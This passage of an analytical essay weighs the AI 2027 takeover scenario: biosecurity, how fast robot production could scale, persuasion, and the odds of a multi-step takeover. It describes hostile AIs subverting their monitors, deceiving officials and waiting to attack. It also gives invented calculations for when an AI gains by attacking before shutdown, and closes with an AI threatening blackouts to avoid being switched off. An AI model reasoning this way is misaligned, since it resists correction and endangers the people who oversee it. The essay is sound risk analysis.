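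Buterin's argument about deterrence also weakens as the AI gets stronger, for the same reason that nuclear deterrence does. By 2030 Consensus-1 could survive a failed biological attack and continue with other weapons. The defences would still save lives in that war, and might turn a quick massacre into the messier conflict that Kokotajlo admits is possible. But they would be a stronger deterrent before the robots existed.

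### Whether today's programmes would be ready

Governments and companies are spending more on biosecurity, mostly to keep human attackers from misusing AI. In autumn 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will use AI to speed up work on medicines and vaccines, and will try to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The full £300 million is little more than £4 per person in Britain, which is enough to fund useful research but too little to provide clean air in every building.

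The United States has also introduced rules on ordering synthetic DNA. These rules could obstruct a terrorist who has to buy DNA from a supplier, but would do little against an AI that made its own.

Better detection is still partly a proposal. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), which draws on exercises about an AI-related biological crisis, lists stronger biological surveillance and early warning among the capabilities the American government should consider. Many countries already test sewage for disease, but most of that testing looks for known germs. The start-up Radical Numerics has a promising tool that it claims can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection. A laboratory could run such a tool without trusting a central AI, if it had a clean copy.

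Air cleaning is further behind. In 2023 ASHRAE, an American engineering society, published a standard for how much clean air a building needs during an outbreak, but owners only have to meet it where local law requires it. Filters and ventilation are old technology, so the main obstacles are cost and the number of buildings. Current programmes could reduce ordinary epidemics and make a human attacker's work harder, but they fall far short of the coverage that Buterin's 18-fold figure requires.

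These defences should be in place before a hostile AI could design or run them. Governments could measure their progress by secretly adding a harmless, unfamiliar genetic sequence to sewage samples from several cities and timing how long laboratories took to report it. Some of the laboratories should do the analysis without the leading company's AI. If the laboratories found the sequence within days, it would be much harder to spread a silent pathogen around the world, as AI 2027's attack requires, than if they took months or never noticed.

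## Whether industry could build a million robots a month within about a year

The biological attack in AI 2027 depends on robots to hunt down the survivors and keep the power stations running afterwards. In the race ending, the special economic zones are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028, a year after superintelligence arrives and about six months after the zones open.

### The plan

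Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in Appendix Q how industry could build a million robots a month within about a year. Superintelligences design robots that are better and cheaper than today's, and convert existing factories to make them. The robots help to build more efficient factories, which make more advanced robots, and the cycle repeats until the robot economy is as large as the human one. By then it needs its own mines and power supply, so the factories will already have made mining robots and solar panels.

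Alexander thinks the AIs would easily get their first factories. He pointed out on Astral Codex Ten in 2025 that the stock market valued OpenAI at more than all the American car companies except Tesla combined, so it could buy Ford. But buying Ford wouldn't give OpenAI control of Ford's parts suppliers. Alexander expects the AIs to begin with human workers in ordinary car plants in places like Detroit, perhaps in zones of only a few blocks. He expects zones in empty desert to come later.

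At first, Agent-5 directs human workers through phones and glasses. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which its publisher Forethought calls a rough research note, estimates that such direction could raise physical output about tenfold. It assumes that workers become twice as productive, that better organisation makes firms three times as productive, and that twice as many people do manual work. The first two gains may overlap, because better organisation raises a firm's output partly by making its workers more productive.

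David Manheim, a public-policy researcher, objected that the best workers may be many times better than average, which would make the estimate too low. Another reader in the LessWrong discussion of *The Industrial Explosion* doubted that the manual workforce could double quickly, since most of the world's workers already do manual jobs. Chatbots also gave novices in the laboratory trial little measurable help with practical work, which is another reason for caution. Agent-5 would be a far better instructor, but nobody has tested how much that would help.

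AI 2027 says the zones' economy would double in about a year on its own, and faster while it can trade with the human economy. With a one-year doubling time, an industry making 200,000 robots a year would reach 400,000 a year after one year, and would need almost six years to reach 12 million a year, or a million a month. Converted factories therefore have to provide nearly all the growth in 2028.

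### Today's robots and the target

A report for the research group Epoch AI, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), estimates how many robots the world made in 2025. A million a month is 12 million a year, and the last column shows how many times output would have to double to reach that.

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Doublings needed |
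|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 9.6 |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 7.2 |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years | 4.4 |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | None |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years | None |

The plan needs robots that can do most factory and construction work. Humanoids are the closest existing type, although a superintelligence might choose another shape. If robots of every kind count, the world passed a million a month years ago, but most of those were robot vacuum cleaners, which can't do this work.

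Denain and Rivière estimate that humanoid robot output would reach about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027 if growth slowed somewhat from its recent pace. A million a month is 12 million a year, which would take another 5.9 doublings. To get there by the end of 2028, output would have to double every two months, three times as fast as it does now. Even the current pace may not last, because output started from a tiny number and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing.

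Denain and Rivière also consider what would happen if robots suddenly became useful enough at the end of 2027 to create enormous demand. They find that three years later the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. In AI 2027, production reaches 12 million a year after one year. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people manage the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots building robots. To match AI 2027, a superintelligence would have to do in one year slightly more than they think people could plausibly do in three.

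### What happened at Willow Run

Alexander's main example of rapid conversion is Willow Run, the Michigan plant where Ford built B-24 bombers. According to Weber's *A Historical Perspective* (2001), the American government asked Ford for 1,200 of them in December 1940, and construction of the plant began in April 1941. Aircraft makers scoffed at the idea. Assembly Magazine reports that a car of the time had about 15,000 parts, while a B-24 had 450,000.

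The doubters looked right for two years. Critics called the plant "Will it Run", according to The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*. It finished only 56 complete bombers in 1942 and 37 in January 1943, according to SlashGear's *Which Planes Did Ford Make During WW2*. Ford's methods needed a fixed design, but the government kept changing the B-24, and every change meant expensive work on the assembly line.

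Senator Harry Truman, who led an investigation into waste in war production, visited Willow Run in April 1942 and again in February 1943. After the second visit, according to Northern Advocate's *Delay In Willow Run Production* (1943), members of his committee blamed the delays on design changes and a shortage of workers. Ford's president, Edsel Ford, told them that more than 10,000 employees had left since the previous summer, about half to join the armed forces. Petrol rationing made the long drive from Detroit difficult, and there was little housing nearby. In August 1943 the Army Air Forces were still complaining about missed production schedules.

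The plant reached its target in April 1944, when workers built 453 bombers in 468 working hours, or about one an hour. That was 40 months after the government's request. But monthly output had grown twelvefold in the previous 15 months, so a slow start doesn't rule out very fast growth later. By the end of the war Willow Run had made 8,685 bombers, including 1,893 kits for other companies to assemble, according to The Henry Ford.

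A superintelligence could have avoided some of these delays. It might have foreseen design faults, planned deliveries better and trained new workers on the job. It would have had more trouble with machine tools that took months to make, or with employees who quit.

Design changes could be an even bigger problem in AI 2027. Agent-5 thinks so quickly that it would keep finding ways to improve its robots, so it would have to either stick to an older design or keep interrupting production. Many of Willow Run's early bombers were out of date before they left the factory, and they were sent to training units. An outdated robot might still be useful for building factories, so Agent-5 could probably accept an older design more easily than an air force could.

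### Wartime growth at three or five times the speed

Kokotajlo and colleagues guess that superintelligences could convert industry about five times faster than people did in the Second World War. Alexander describes the same conversion as taking one year instead of three, and doubts even that. At those speeds, Willow Run's 40 months would shrink to eight months or about 13. If work began in December 2027, eight months would easily meet AI 2027's deadline, and 13 would miss it by a few weeks. If work began only when the zones opened, both would miss it.

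Denain and Rivière calculate that during wartime mobilisation, industry-wide American output grew about 2.8-fold a year for fighter planes and 4.5-fold for tanks. The table shows how long robot production would take to grow from 200,000 a year to 12 million at those rates, and at three and five times the speed.

| Growth rate | Wartime speed | Three times faster | Five times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
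| Fighter planes, 2.8-fold a year | 48 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| Tanks, 4.5-fold a year | 33 months | 11 months | 7 months |

So if AI 2027's assumption about speed is right, and conversion starts as soon as superintelligence arrives, its figure of a million robots a month by the end of 2028 is reasonable. But no industry has ever had a superintelligent manager, so there is no direct evidence for "five times faster". Kokotajlo and colleagues say they are very uncertain about it.

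Kokotajlo's guesses vary widely. In the LessWrong discussion of *How quickly could robots scale up*, he guessed that the world could make a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence, more than 80 times the figure in AI 2027. He suggested tenfold growth every year for five years as a baseline for what people could do without superintelligence. The post's author, Benjamin Todd, replied that the wartime economy hadn't quite managed that, but agreed that superintelligence might make growth another five times faster.

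The agreement among these estimates is weak evidence that the speed is right, because they are not fully independent. Astral Codex Ten refers readers to Todd's post for the detailed robot numbers, and Appendix Q recommends an earlier Forethought report and largely shares its account.

### How many robots the car industry could make

Todd argues in *How quickly could robots scale up?* that the world already has enough factories. It makes about 90 million cars a year at about 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms in total. A humanoid robot weighs about 80 kilograms. If converted car factories produced half that total weight in robots, they could make roughly a billion a year. Todd thinks this might take less than five years.

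By the same method, 12 million robots a year would need only about 1.4 per cent of the car industry. But weight is a poor guide to how hard something is to make. Denain and Rivière use floor space instead. They estimate that a humanoid factory could make about 0.09 robots per square foot each year, close to the 0.1 cars per square foot that car factories make. Making 12 million robots a year would then take about 133 million square feet, or about 15 per cent of the space in the world's car factories. That is about ten times Todd's share, but most car production could still continue.

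The floor-space estimate is also optimistic. It is based on RoboFab, where Agility makes 150 to 500 humanoids a year and eventually hopes to make 10,000. Denain and Rivière assume it will reach 60 per cent of that goal, which is 12 to 40 times its present output. If robot factories stayed as unproductive as RoboFab is now, building a million robots a month would need more space than the whole car industry has.

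Labour looks like a smaller obstacle. Scaling up the report's estimates gives about 48,000 construction workers and 48,000 to 144,000 factory staff. Scaling up RoboFab's staffing plans would give close to a million factory workers, but large factories usually need fewer people per robot. Even a million workers is a modest number for the United States and China together.

Money is probably not the main obstacle either. Todd puts the cost of a humanoid at about $100,000 and expects it to fall by 20 per cent each time output doubles, as the cost of solar power did. After 9.6 doublings, a robot would cost about $12,000, and 12 million of them about $140 billion. Even at today's price, they would cost $1.2 trillion, which is within the trillions that Wall Street invests in the story.

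Without converted factories, Todd thinks growth would be much slower. Tesla more than doubled its car output in many individual years, but an industry that doubled annually would need about ten years to go from 10,000 robots a year to 12 million, or a million a month, and 17 years to reach a billion a year. He guesses that superintelligence could make growth two to ten times faster than the historical pace, so the ten years might shrink to between one and five.

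### Whether a robot economy could double in a year

Appendix Q supports its one-year doubling time by claiming that a modern car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. To estimate a factory's weight, Kokotajlo and colleagues start with the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tons and has 2.77 million square feet of floor. Tesla's Shanghai factory has 4.5 million square feet, so at the same weight per square foot it would weigh about 593,000 tons. It makes 750,000 cars a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons. It therefore produces its own weight in just under five months, and perhaps sooner, since a skyscraper needs heavier supports than a factory.

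The arithmetic is right, but Tesla's plant produces its own weight in cars, not in factory machinery. Another factory would need presses, robotic arms and control systems, which other companies make. The cars also get much of their weight from steel, glass and finished parts brought in from outside, so suppliers do much of the work of making the cars.

Forethought has a better method, which compares dollar values instead of weights. American manufacturers add about 48 cents of value a year for every dollar of buildings and equipment they use. Value added excludes the cost of materials bought from others, so it avoids one fault of the weight comparison. At that rate, manufacturers would need about 25 months to add as much value as their buildings and equipment are worth, five times as long as in the weight calculation. Forethought then assumes that AI management makes production two to four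 times faster, which shortens the doubling time to between six months and a year.

Forethought's second method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, directed as well as the best people, might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But rapid growth needs new factories, which cost far more than the share of an existing factory included in a robot's price. After allowing for this, and for AI replacing paid managers and engineers, Forethought again arrives at about a year. Elsewhere in the analysis, however, it says the first doublings would probably take "a few years".

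Some LessWrong readers found *The Industrial Explosion* far too cautious. One expected a superintelligence to develop nanotechnology in a single laboratory within days, which would make ordinary robots almost irrelevant. Others thought it too optimistic, because sudden demand for energy and raw materials would raise prices sharply. One pointed out that a factory powered by solar panels can't double faster than the panels can collect the energy needed to make more panels. Collecting that energy takes about a year with today's technology, though another reader noted that some living plants double in days.

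In 2028 the zones could avoid this limit by buying power and materials from the rest of the economy. The limit would matter more in 2029, when the zones have outgrown the rest of the economy. One reader estimated that Forethought expects growth to be two to four times slower than in AI 2027. At that pace, industry would reach a million robots a month between the end of 2029 and the end of 2031.

AI 2027's account of the following years is harder to reconcile with its own growth rate. In Appendix Q, economic growth accelerates about 30-fold over a few years, which would shorten the doubling time from 20 years to about eight months. If robot output grew that fast from the end of 2028, the zones would have made roughly 50 million robots by mid-2030, about one for every 160 people. That would be a formidable army, but it seems far too few robots to fill large parts of the ocean with industry,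 as happens in the story. Either growth would have to be much faster in 2029, or the factories would have to run with very few robots.

### Which parts would run short

A humanoid factory also needs parts. Denain and Rivière compared the world's output of each component with the number one robot needs. The scarcest are precision reducers, gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into slower, stronger movement. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40. The table shows how many humanoids current supplies could equip if no other industry used them, and how much each supply would have to grow.

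| Component | Humanoids a year from current supply | Growth needed for 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 24-fold |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 24-fold |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million | 12-fold |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million | About 10-fold |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | 8-fold |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 2.6-fold |

Denain and Rivière think strong demand could raise reducer output 10 to 30 times by 2030, so a 24-fold increase over three years is plausible. Making reducers requires great precision but, unlike making computer chips, no clean rooms. Dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers per robot if other companies copied Tesla's current Optimus, which has about 50 motorised joints in each hand.

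Agent-5 could avoid some of this shortage by redesigning the robot. A robot on wheels needs no knees or ankles, and the company Physical Intelligence has done precise work with simple grippers. Such a redesign may be one of the most useful things a superintelligence could do for the plan, because it would save months of building reducer factories.

The United States would have a harder time than China. Many parts suppliers, robot makers and their customers are close together in Chinese industrial areas. New factories can take as little as six to nine months to build in China, compared with two years or more in most Western countries. American companies could convert car plants in six to ten months, but in AI 2027 they would be doing so during an arms race with China, a major supplier of their parts.

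Other inputs look less limiting at this scale, though some are hard to judge:

- **Magnets.** Compact motors usually contain rare-earth magnets, so a shortage of magnets would quickly become a shortage of motors. Motor production has to grow less than reducer production, but new mines and refineries could take longer to build than gear factories.
- **Batteries.** One participant in the discussion of *How quickly could robots scale up* had seen an estimate that a billion robots a year would need ten times the world's current lithium production. By that estimate, 12 million would need about 12 per cent of it.
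- **Chips.** Todd estimates that running a robot's AI might initially cost $10 an hour. For 12 million robots working continuously, that would be about $1 trillion a year, much of it for computing power that Agent-5 would also want. He expects the cost to fall threefold each year.
- **Electricity.** At the 0.3 kilowatts Todd gives for Tesla's Optimus, 12 million robots would use 3.6 gigawatts, less than twice what OpenBrain's data centres use in late 2025. Making the robots and their materials would take more.

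A shortage of even one cheap part can stop an assembly line. A reader of Todd's post argued that factories usually shut down because of missing materials, and that a car plant depends on several layers of suppliers across a region. He thought it would take 20 years to get precise, many-jointed robots from the laboratory to mass production. That estimate assumes human engineers, but Agent-5 would also depend on suppliers and would have to expand thousands of companies at once.

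### What today's robots can do

Robots already do plenty of useful work, but mostly in specialised jobs. Robotic arms help make cars and electronics, and four-legged robots do inspections and patrols. Denain and Rivière wrote in April 2026 that most humanoids "can't do much genuinely useful work". A million such humanoids would add little to a robot economy.

Software may be a bigger obstacle than hardware. A participant in the discussion of *How quickly could robots scale up* described a robot that students built from about $30,000 of parts. Under a person's remote control, it could cook, make coffee and fold laundry. If its hardware is already good enough for such tasks, a superintelligence that controlled it as well as a person does could make existing designs much more useful almost at once. This supports AI 2027, although a few household tasks on video don't show that the robot could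 work a factory shift every day.

Useful robots can also take years to spread. A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* described a company whose robots worked well but still weren't everywhere six years later. He suspected that reliability, repairs and low profits had held them back. He also said that Waymo's self-driving cars work but will need years to replace most taxis. An AI with unlimited money could ignore low profits, but its robots would still need repairs.

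Repairs could take a lot of labour, because the robots would work day and night under the plan. Suppose a million robots each break down once every 1,000 hours. There would be 1,000 breakdowns an hour, and if each repair took one technician four hours, 4,000 technicians would be busy at any moment. If the robots broke down every 100 hours, 40,000 technicians would be busy. Robots could eventually repair one another, but people would have to repair the first ones.

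Small error rates also add up on an assembly line. If 100 robots each do one step and succeed 99 per cent of the time, only 37 per cent of products will be made without a mistake. At 99.9 per cent per step the figure is 90 per cent, and at 99.99 per cent it is 99 per cent. A robot that looks almost perfect in a demonstration could therefore be too unreliable for a factory.

### Figures that would show whether the plan is on course

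If humanoid output keeps doubling every six months, manufacturers will make about 64,000 robots in 2026 and 256,000 in 2027. If output falls well short of that, a superintelligence would need more doublings to reach a million a month. Repeat orders from customers who use the robots for ordinary work would be more informative than total output, because research and marketing can't use millions of robots.

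Reducer output may be the earliest sign that industry could build robots this fast. Denain and Rivière expect it to double by 2028 under current expansion plans, enough for about a million humanoids a year. Building 12 million a year would look much more achievable if reducer output were on course to grow tenfold, or if new robots needed far fewer reducers.

Factories could show how reliable their robots are by publishing how often a robot completes each step without help and how many hours it works between breakdowns. Success rates of 99.9 per cent or more on unfamiliar tasks, with over 1,000 hours between breakdowns, would suggest that robots were ready to help build factories. Success rates around 95 per cent would mean people still had to stand beside them.

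The best test of AI 2027's speed would be to have AIs plan and manage the conversion of real factories. Ford took eight to ten months to convert its Louisville plant to electric cars. A similar job would take about two months if done five times faster, and about three months if done three times faster. If AI-managed conversions got close to those times, and the converted plants quickly reached full output, the scenario's schedule would be credible. If they still took eight months, the first converted factories would not make any robots until most of 2028 was over.

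## Which of these powers the takeover story needs

The robots in AI 2027 need land, money and permission, all of which Agent-5 gets through politics. The robots then free the AI from depending on human workers, and weapons let it remove anyone who resists. Weapons also affect the politics, since fear of new ones makes both governments open the special economic zones. If one of these powers proved impossible, the effect on the plot would depend on whether the AI could do the same job another way.

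### Without superhuman persuasion

Kokotajlo and colleagues claim that the story would make sense even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander says the team only weakly predicted superpersuasion, and calls the plot "overdetermined" enough to work without it. They reason that many important people already believe the AI is safe, and that officials have many other worries, such as voters, jobs and China.

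A less persuasive Agent-5 would still be the world's best engineer and analyst. Building its fake tool for reading an AI's thoughts takes great programming skill, and officials consult Agent-5 because its advice is good. A fair test of whether the takeover depends on persuasion would therefore remove only Agent-5's charm and political talent.

The decisions of late 2027 hardly depend on either. The committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4 before Agent-5 exists, and if two members had switched their votes, the story would have reached its other ending. In November, China's leader offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause, and most Americans support talks. OpenBrain's leaders argue that the president shouldn't stop while he is winning, and he agrees.

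Agent-5 probably wouldn't need much charm to get the economic zones either. Alexander imagines that full automation would make an economy grow by 50 per cent a year, and half-hearted automation by 25 per cent. If two countries started level, the fully automated one would have an economy 1.7 times as large after three years. A government that believed those figures would need little persuading. The request for factories wouldn't look suspicious, because a loyal superintelligence would also want to automate quickly, to cure diseases sooner. In the slowdown ending, the American president chooses to race after a trustworthy AI has set out his options, and the zones are then set up.

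The lobbyist claim is weakest for the period from 2028, when the zones open, to late 2029, when the robots could overpower everyone. During that time, the AI needs people to keep consenting while their jobs disappear. The public is already hostile in October 2027, when Congress is issuing subpoenas and a fifth of Americans call AI the country's most important problem. In the story, this hostility fades because Agent-5 manages the change so well that people are happy to be replaced. Even suspicious people often mellow after long conversations with it.

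A typical lobbyist could do neither of these things, and would be attempting them during a presidential election. Money might help, since the zones pay displaced workers very high salaries and governments can afford generous support. But lobbyists usually fail to get large policy changes even when the public isn't angry.

So evidence that AIs can't persuade people of anything they like does little to weaken the plot before the zones open, and somewhat more after that. If they can't, more of the plot also depends on human choices. Alexander thinks events would move too fast for a public campaign or new laws, which would leave the outcome to a company's leaders, safety team and ordinary employees. In that case, AI 2027 is largely a forecast of how a few people would behave under pressure.

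### Without new weapons

The promise of new weapons matters more to the plot than the weapons themselves. Agent-5 is inside the American armed forces well before either country has its new arsenal. Even if the insect-sized drones and missile interceptors never worked, the AI would still help command existing missiles, aircraft and ordinary drones, and it would also have tens of millions of robots by mid-2030.

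Removing the pathogens would change the ending more. Kokotajlo can imagine a messy war instead, which would give people time to organise and perhaps use any nuclear weapons they still controlled. In the same discussion, a reader, Viliam, argued that the AI would attack in several ways at once and could ignore survivors in hiding, because they could never build a competing economy without being noticed. His argument is persuasive only if the AI already has its own economy.

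Consensus-1 might not need to start a war. It is already covering the prairies with factories and solar panels, and people need farmland. If it kept expanding and nobody could stop it, most people would eventually starve.

### Without robots

Alexander says a hostile superintelligence would want its own industrial base so it could kill everyone "without the lights going out". As RAND noted, it couldn't outlast its victims unless it could run without human maintenance. It would also need to replace its chips as they wore out.

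In Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra of METR, a group that measures what AIs can do, discussed this problem with the journalist Timothy B. Lee. Cotra calls AIs "self-sufficient" if they could keep growing in number after every human had died, and she thinks they would need to be self-sufficient before they could drive humans extinct. She thinks AIs will more likely than not reach self-sufficiency within ten years. Lee's median is 50 years, and he puts the chance of it happening within 20 years below 10 per cent. Neither of them assumes a superintelligence in 2027, so their forecasts don't refute AI 2027's schedule of about two and a half years.

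Lee's example of a hidden obstacle is the chip industry. He thinks that if its workers vanished and left only machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because the workers know many settings and tricks that nobody has written down. Cotra replied that companies would have good commercial reasons to train AIs in this work, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks and learn the rest by trial and error. Her reply is especially strong for an AI as patient as Consensus-1, which could learn from the workers while they were still alive.

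The AI would also need many robots. Lee guesses that a society run by an AI would need tens of millions of people for physical tasks, such as working at a mine in Chile or climbing a telephone pole. At a steady million robots a month, an AI could have ten million in ten months, but at a tenth of that rate it would need more than eight years. Robots can work through the night, so each might replace several people, but they also break down. The scenario's rate of robot production is therefore roughly what its ending requires, and a large shortfall would delay the killing by years.

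An AI without robots could instead direct human workers through cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks an AI could run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could replace people, although he hopes nobody would put up with it. An AI that controlled the police and the army might not give people a choice. That would be a takeover without extinction, because the AI would need its workers alive. Like a human dictator, it would also have to guard against strikes, sabotage and disloyal soldiers.

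Cotra suggests that a superintelligence might skip robots and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks such a technology could take decades. If it came quickly, the evidence about gearboxes and car factories would no longer matter much, but the AI would still have replaced human labour before it killed anyone. Replacing human labour is the only thing the extinction ending requires, and robots are the best-understood way to do it.

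*AI could defeat all of us combined*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity if they outnumbered people, had more resources and coordinated against them. On this argument, a takeover depends less on intelligence and more on resources, and a copy of an AI in a data centre has only the resources that somebody gives it.

### Why the two sides reach different totals

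Sceptics tend to see a takeover as a chain of steps that must all succeed. Suppose the steps are winning permission, building robots and defeating resistance, and each has a 70 per cent chance of success. All the numbers in this example are invented. If the steps are independent, the chance that all three succeed is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent.

People who find the scenario plausible tend to think that each step can be achieved in several ways. For example, an AI could win permission through good advice or through fear of China. If each step has two independent routes, each with a 50 per cent chance of working, both routes fail 25 per cent of the time, so the step succeeds 75 per cent of the time. The chance that all three steps succeed is then 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42 per cent. This is higher than the sceptics' total, even though each route is less likely to work.

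Real routes are unlikely to be independent, because one event can block several of them. If officials discovered that Agent-5 had lied to them, they would distrust both its advice and its warnings about China. Slow factory-building would delay both robots and new weapons. Tom Davidson, the Forethought researcher, suggested in the discussion with Kokotajlo that a hostile AI might have to avoid any plan that another AI could expose in terms people understood. The risk of exposure could therefore rule out many plans.

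Dependence doesn't always lower the total, however. The table shows two ways it could change the 42 per cent while each route's overall chance stays at 50 per cent.

| Invented assumption | Chance that all three steps succeed |
|---|---|
| Both routes to each step are independent | 42% |
| Both routes to a step always succeed or fail together | 12.5% |
| There is a 30% chance that people discover the plot and block every route; otherwise all routes are independent | 54% |

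In the second row, the spare routes don't help because they never work when the first route fails. In the third row, people discover the plot 30 per cent of the time, which makes every route fail. To keep its overall chance at 50 per cent, each route must work 71 per cent of the time when the plot is undiscovered. Without discovery, each step succeeds about 92 per cent of the time, and all three succeed 77 per cent of the time. Multiplying by the 70 per cent chance of avoiding discovery gives a 54 per cent chance of overall success.

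The sceptics' calculation has a similar problem. An AI that has won the government's trust will find it much easier to get factories, and one with factories will find it easier to defeat resistance. If the first step has a 70 per cent chance and each later step has a 90 per cent chance if the previous one succeeds, the chance that all three succeed is 57 per cent instead of 34. Much of the disagreement over AI 2027 is therefore about how much the steps depend on one another, and listing more steps or routes won't settle it.

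### Deterrence by partial failure

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin suggests that a good chance of partial failure could deter an already powerful AI. Whether it would depends on how much the AI has to lose.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI values complete control at 100, its present influence at 80 and defeat at zero. An attack with a 70 per cent chance of success is worth 70 to it, so it does better by not attacking. It would attack only if its chance of success were above 80 per cent. But if it expected its owners to shut it down soon, its present position might be worth only 10, and it would attack at any chance above 10 per cent. Deterrence therefore works better on an AI that expects to keep its influence. A plan to shut down a dangerous AI could provoke the attack that the plan was meant to prevent, unless people shut the AI down before it could respond.

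AI 2027's answer to Buterin is that the AI waits until failure is very unlikely, as Agent-5 and Consensus-1 do. So Buterin's defences might stop the AI from attacking in 2028 but only delay the attack.

Whether an AI would do better to wait before attacking depends on the risk of discovery. Suppose it would have a 60 per cent chance of winning if it attacked today and a 95 per cent chance if it stayed undiscovered for two years and then attacked, and that discovery would mean defeat. With a 5 per cent risk of discovery each year, waiting gives it an 86 per cent chance of winning. With a 25 per cent risk each year, waiting gives it only a 53 per cent chance, so it would do better to attack now. Good monitoring might therefore lead the AI to attack earlier, but from a weaker position.

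In AI 2027, waiting gets safer for the AIs over time, because they have subverted the systems that monitor them and people trust them more with every week that passes without a betrayal. Lukas Finnveden, another participant in the discussion with Kokotajlo, expects people to keep making AIs smarter until the AIs stop bungling their plans.

Deterrence could last only if defences improved fast enough to keep the AI's chance of success low. Buterin thinks people can influence how able the leading AI is to eliminate everyone else. He would also slow the development of superintelligence, perhaps through a treaty on the most advanced computer hardware, because ten years would leave more time to build defences than three. Some of the technology that secures hardware against attack could also help countries check that others kept to the treaty.

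### Doing great harm without winning

An AI that couldn't take over could still kill a great many people. In December 2027, Agent-5 might cause widespread blackouts or help start a war before anyone switched it off. An AI with a deadly pathogen but no robots might kill much of humanity and then stop running when the power failed.

Agent-5 has no reason to do this, because it wants to survive and is willing to wait. Another AI might misjudge its own strength, have a goal that didn't require its survival, or expect a rival AI to attack first. The obstacles to a complete takeover, such as the shortage of robots, would do little to stop an AI like that. They reduce the risk of extinction much more than the risk of a smaller catastrophe.

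The ability to do harm could also protect an AI that wasn't yet strong enough to win. Just as nuclear weapons protect North Korea from far stronger countries, an AI that could credibly threaten to black out a continent might persuade a government to leave it running. It could use the extra time to build the robots it lacked.
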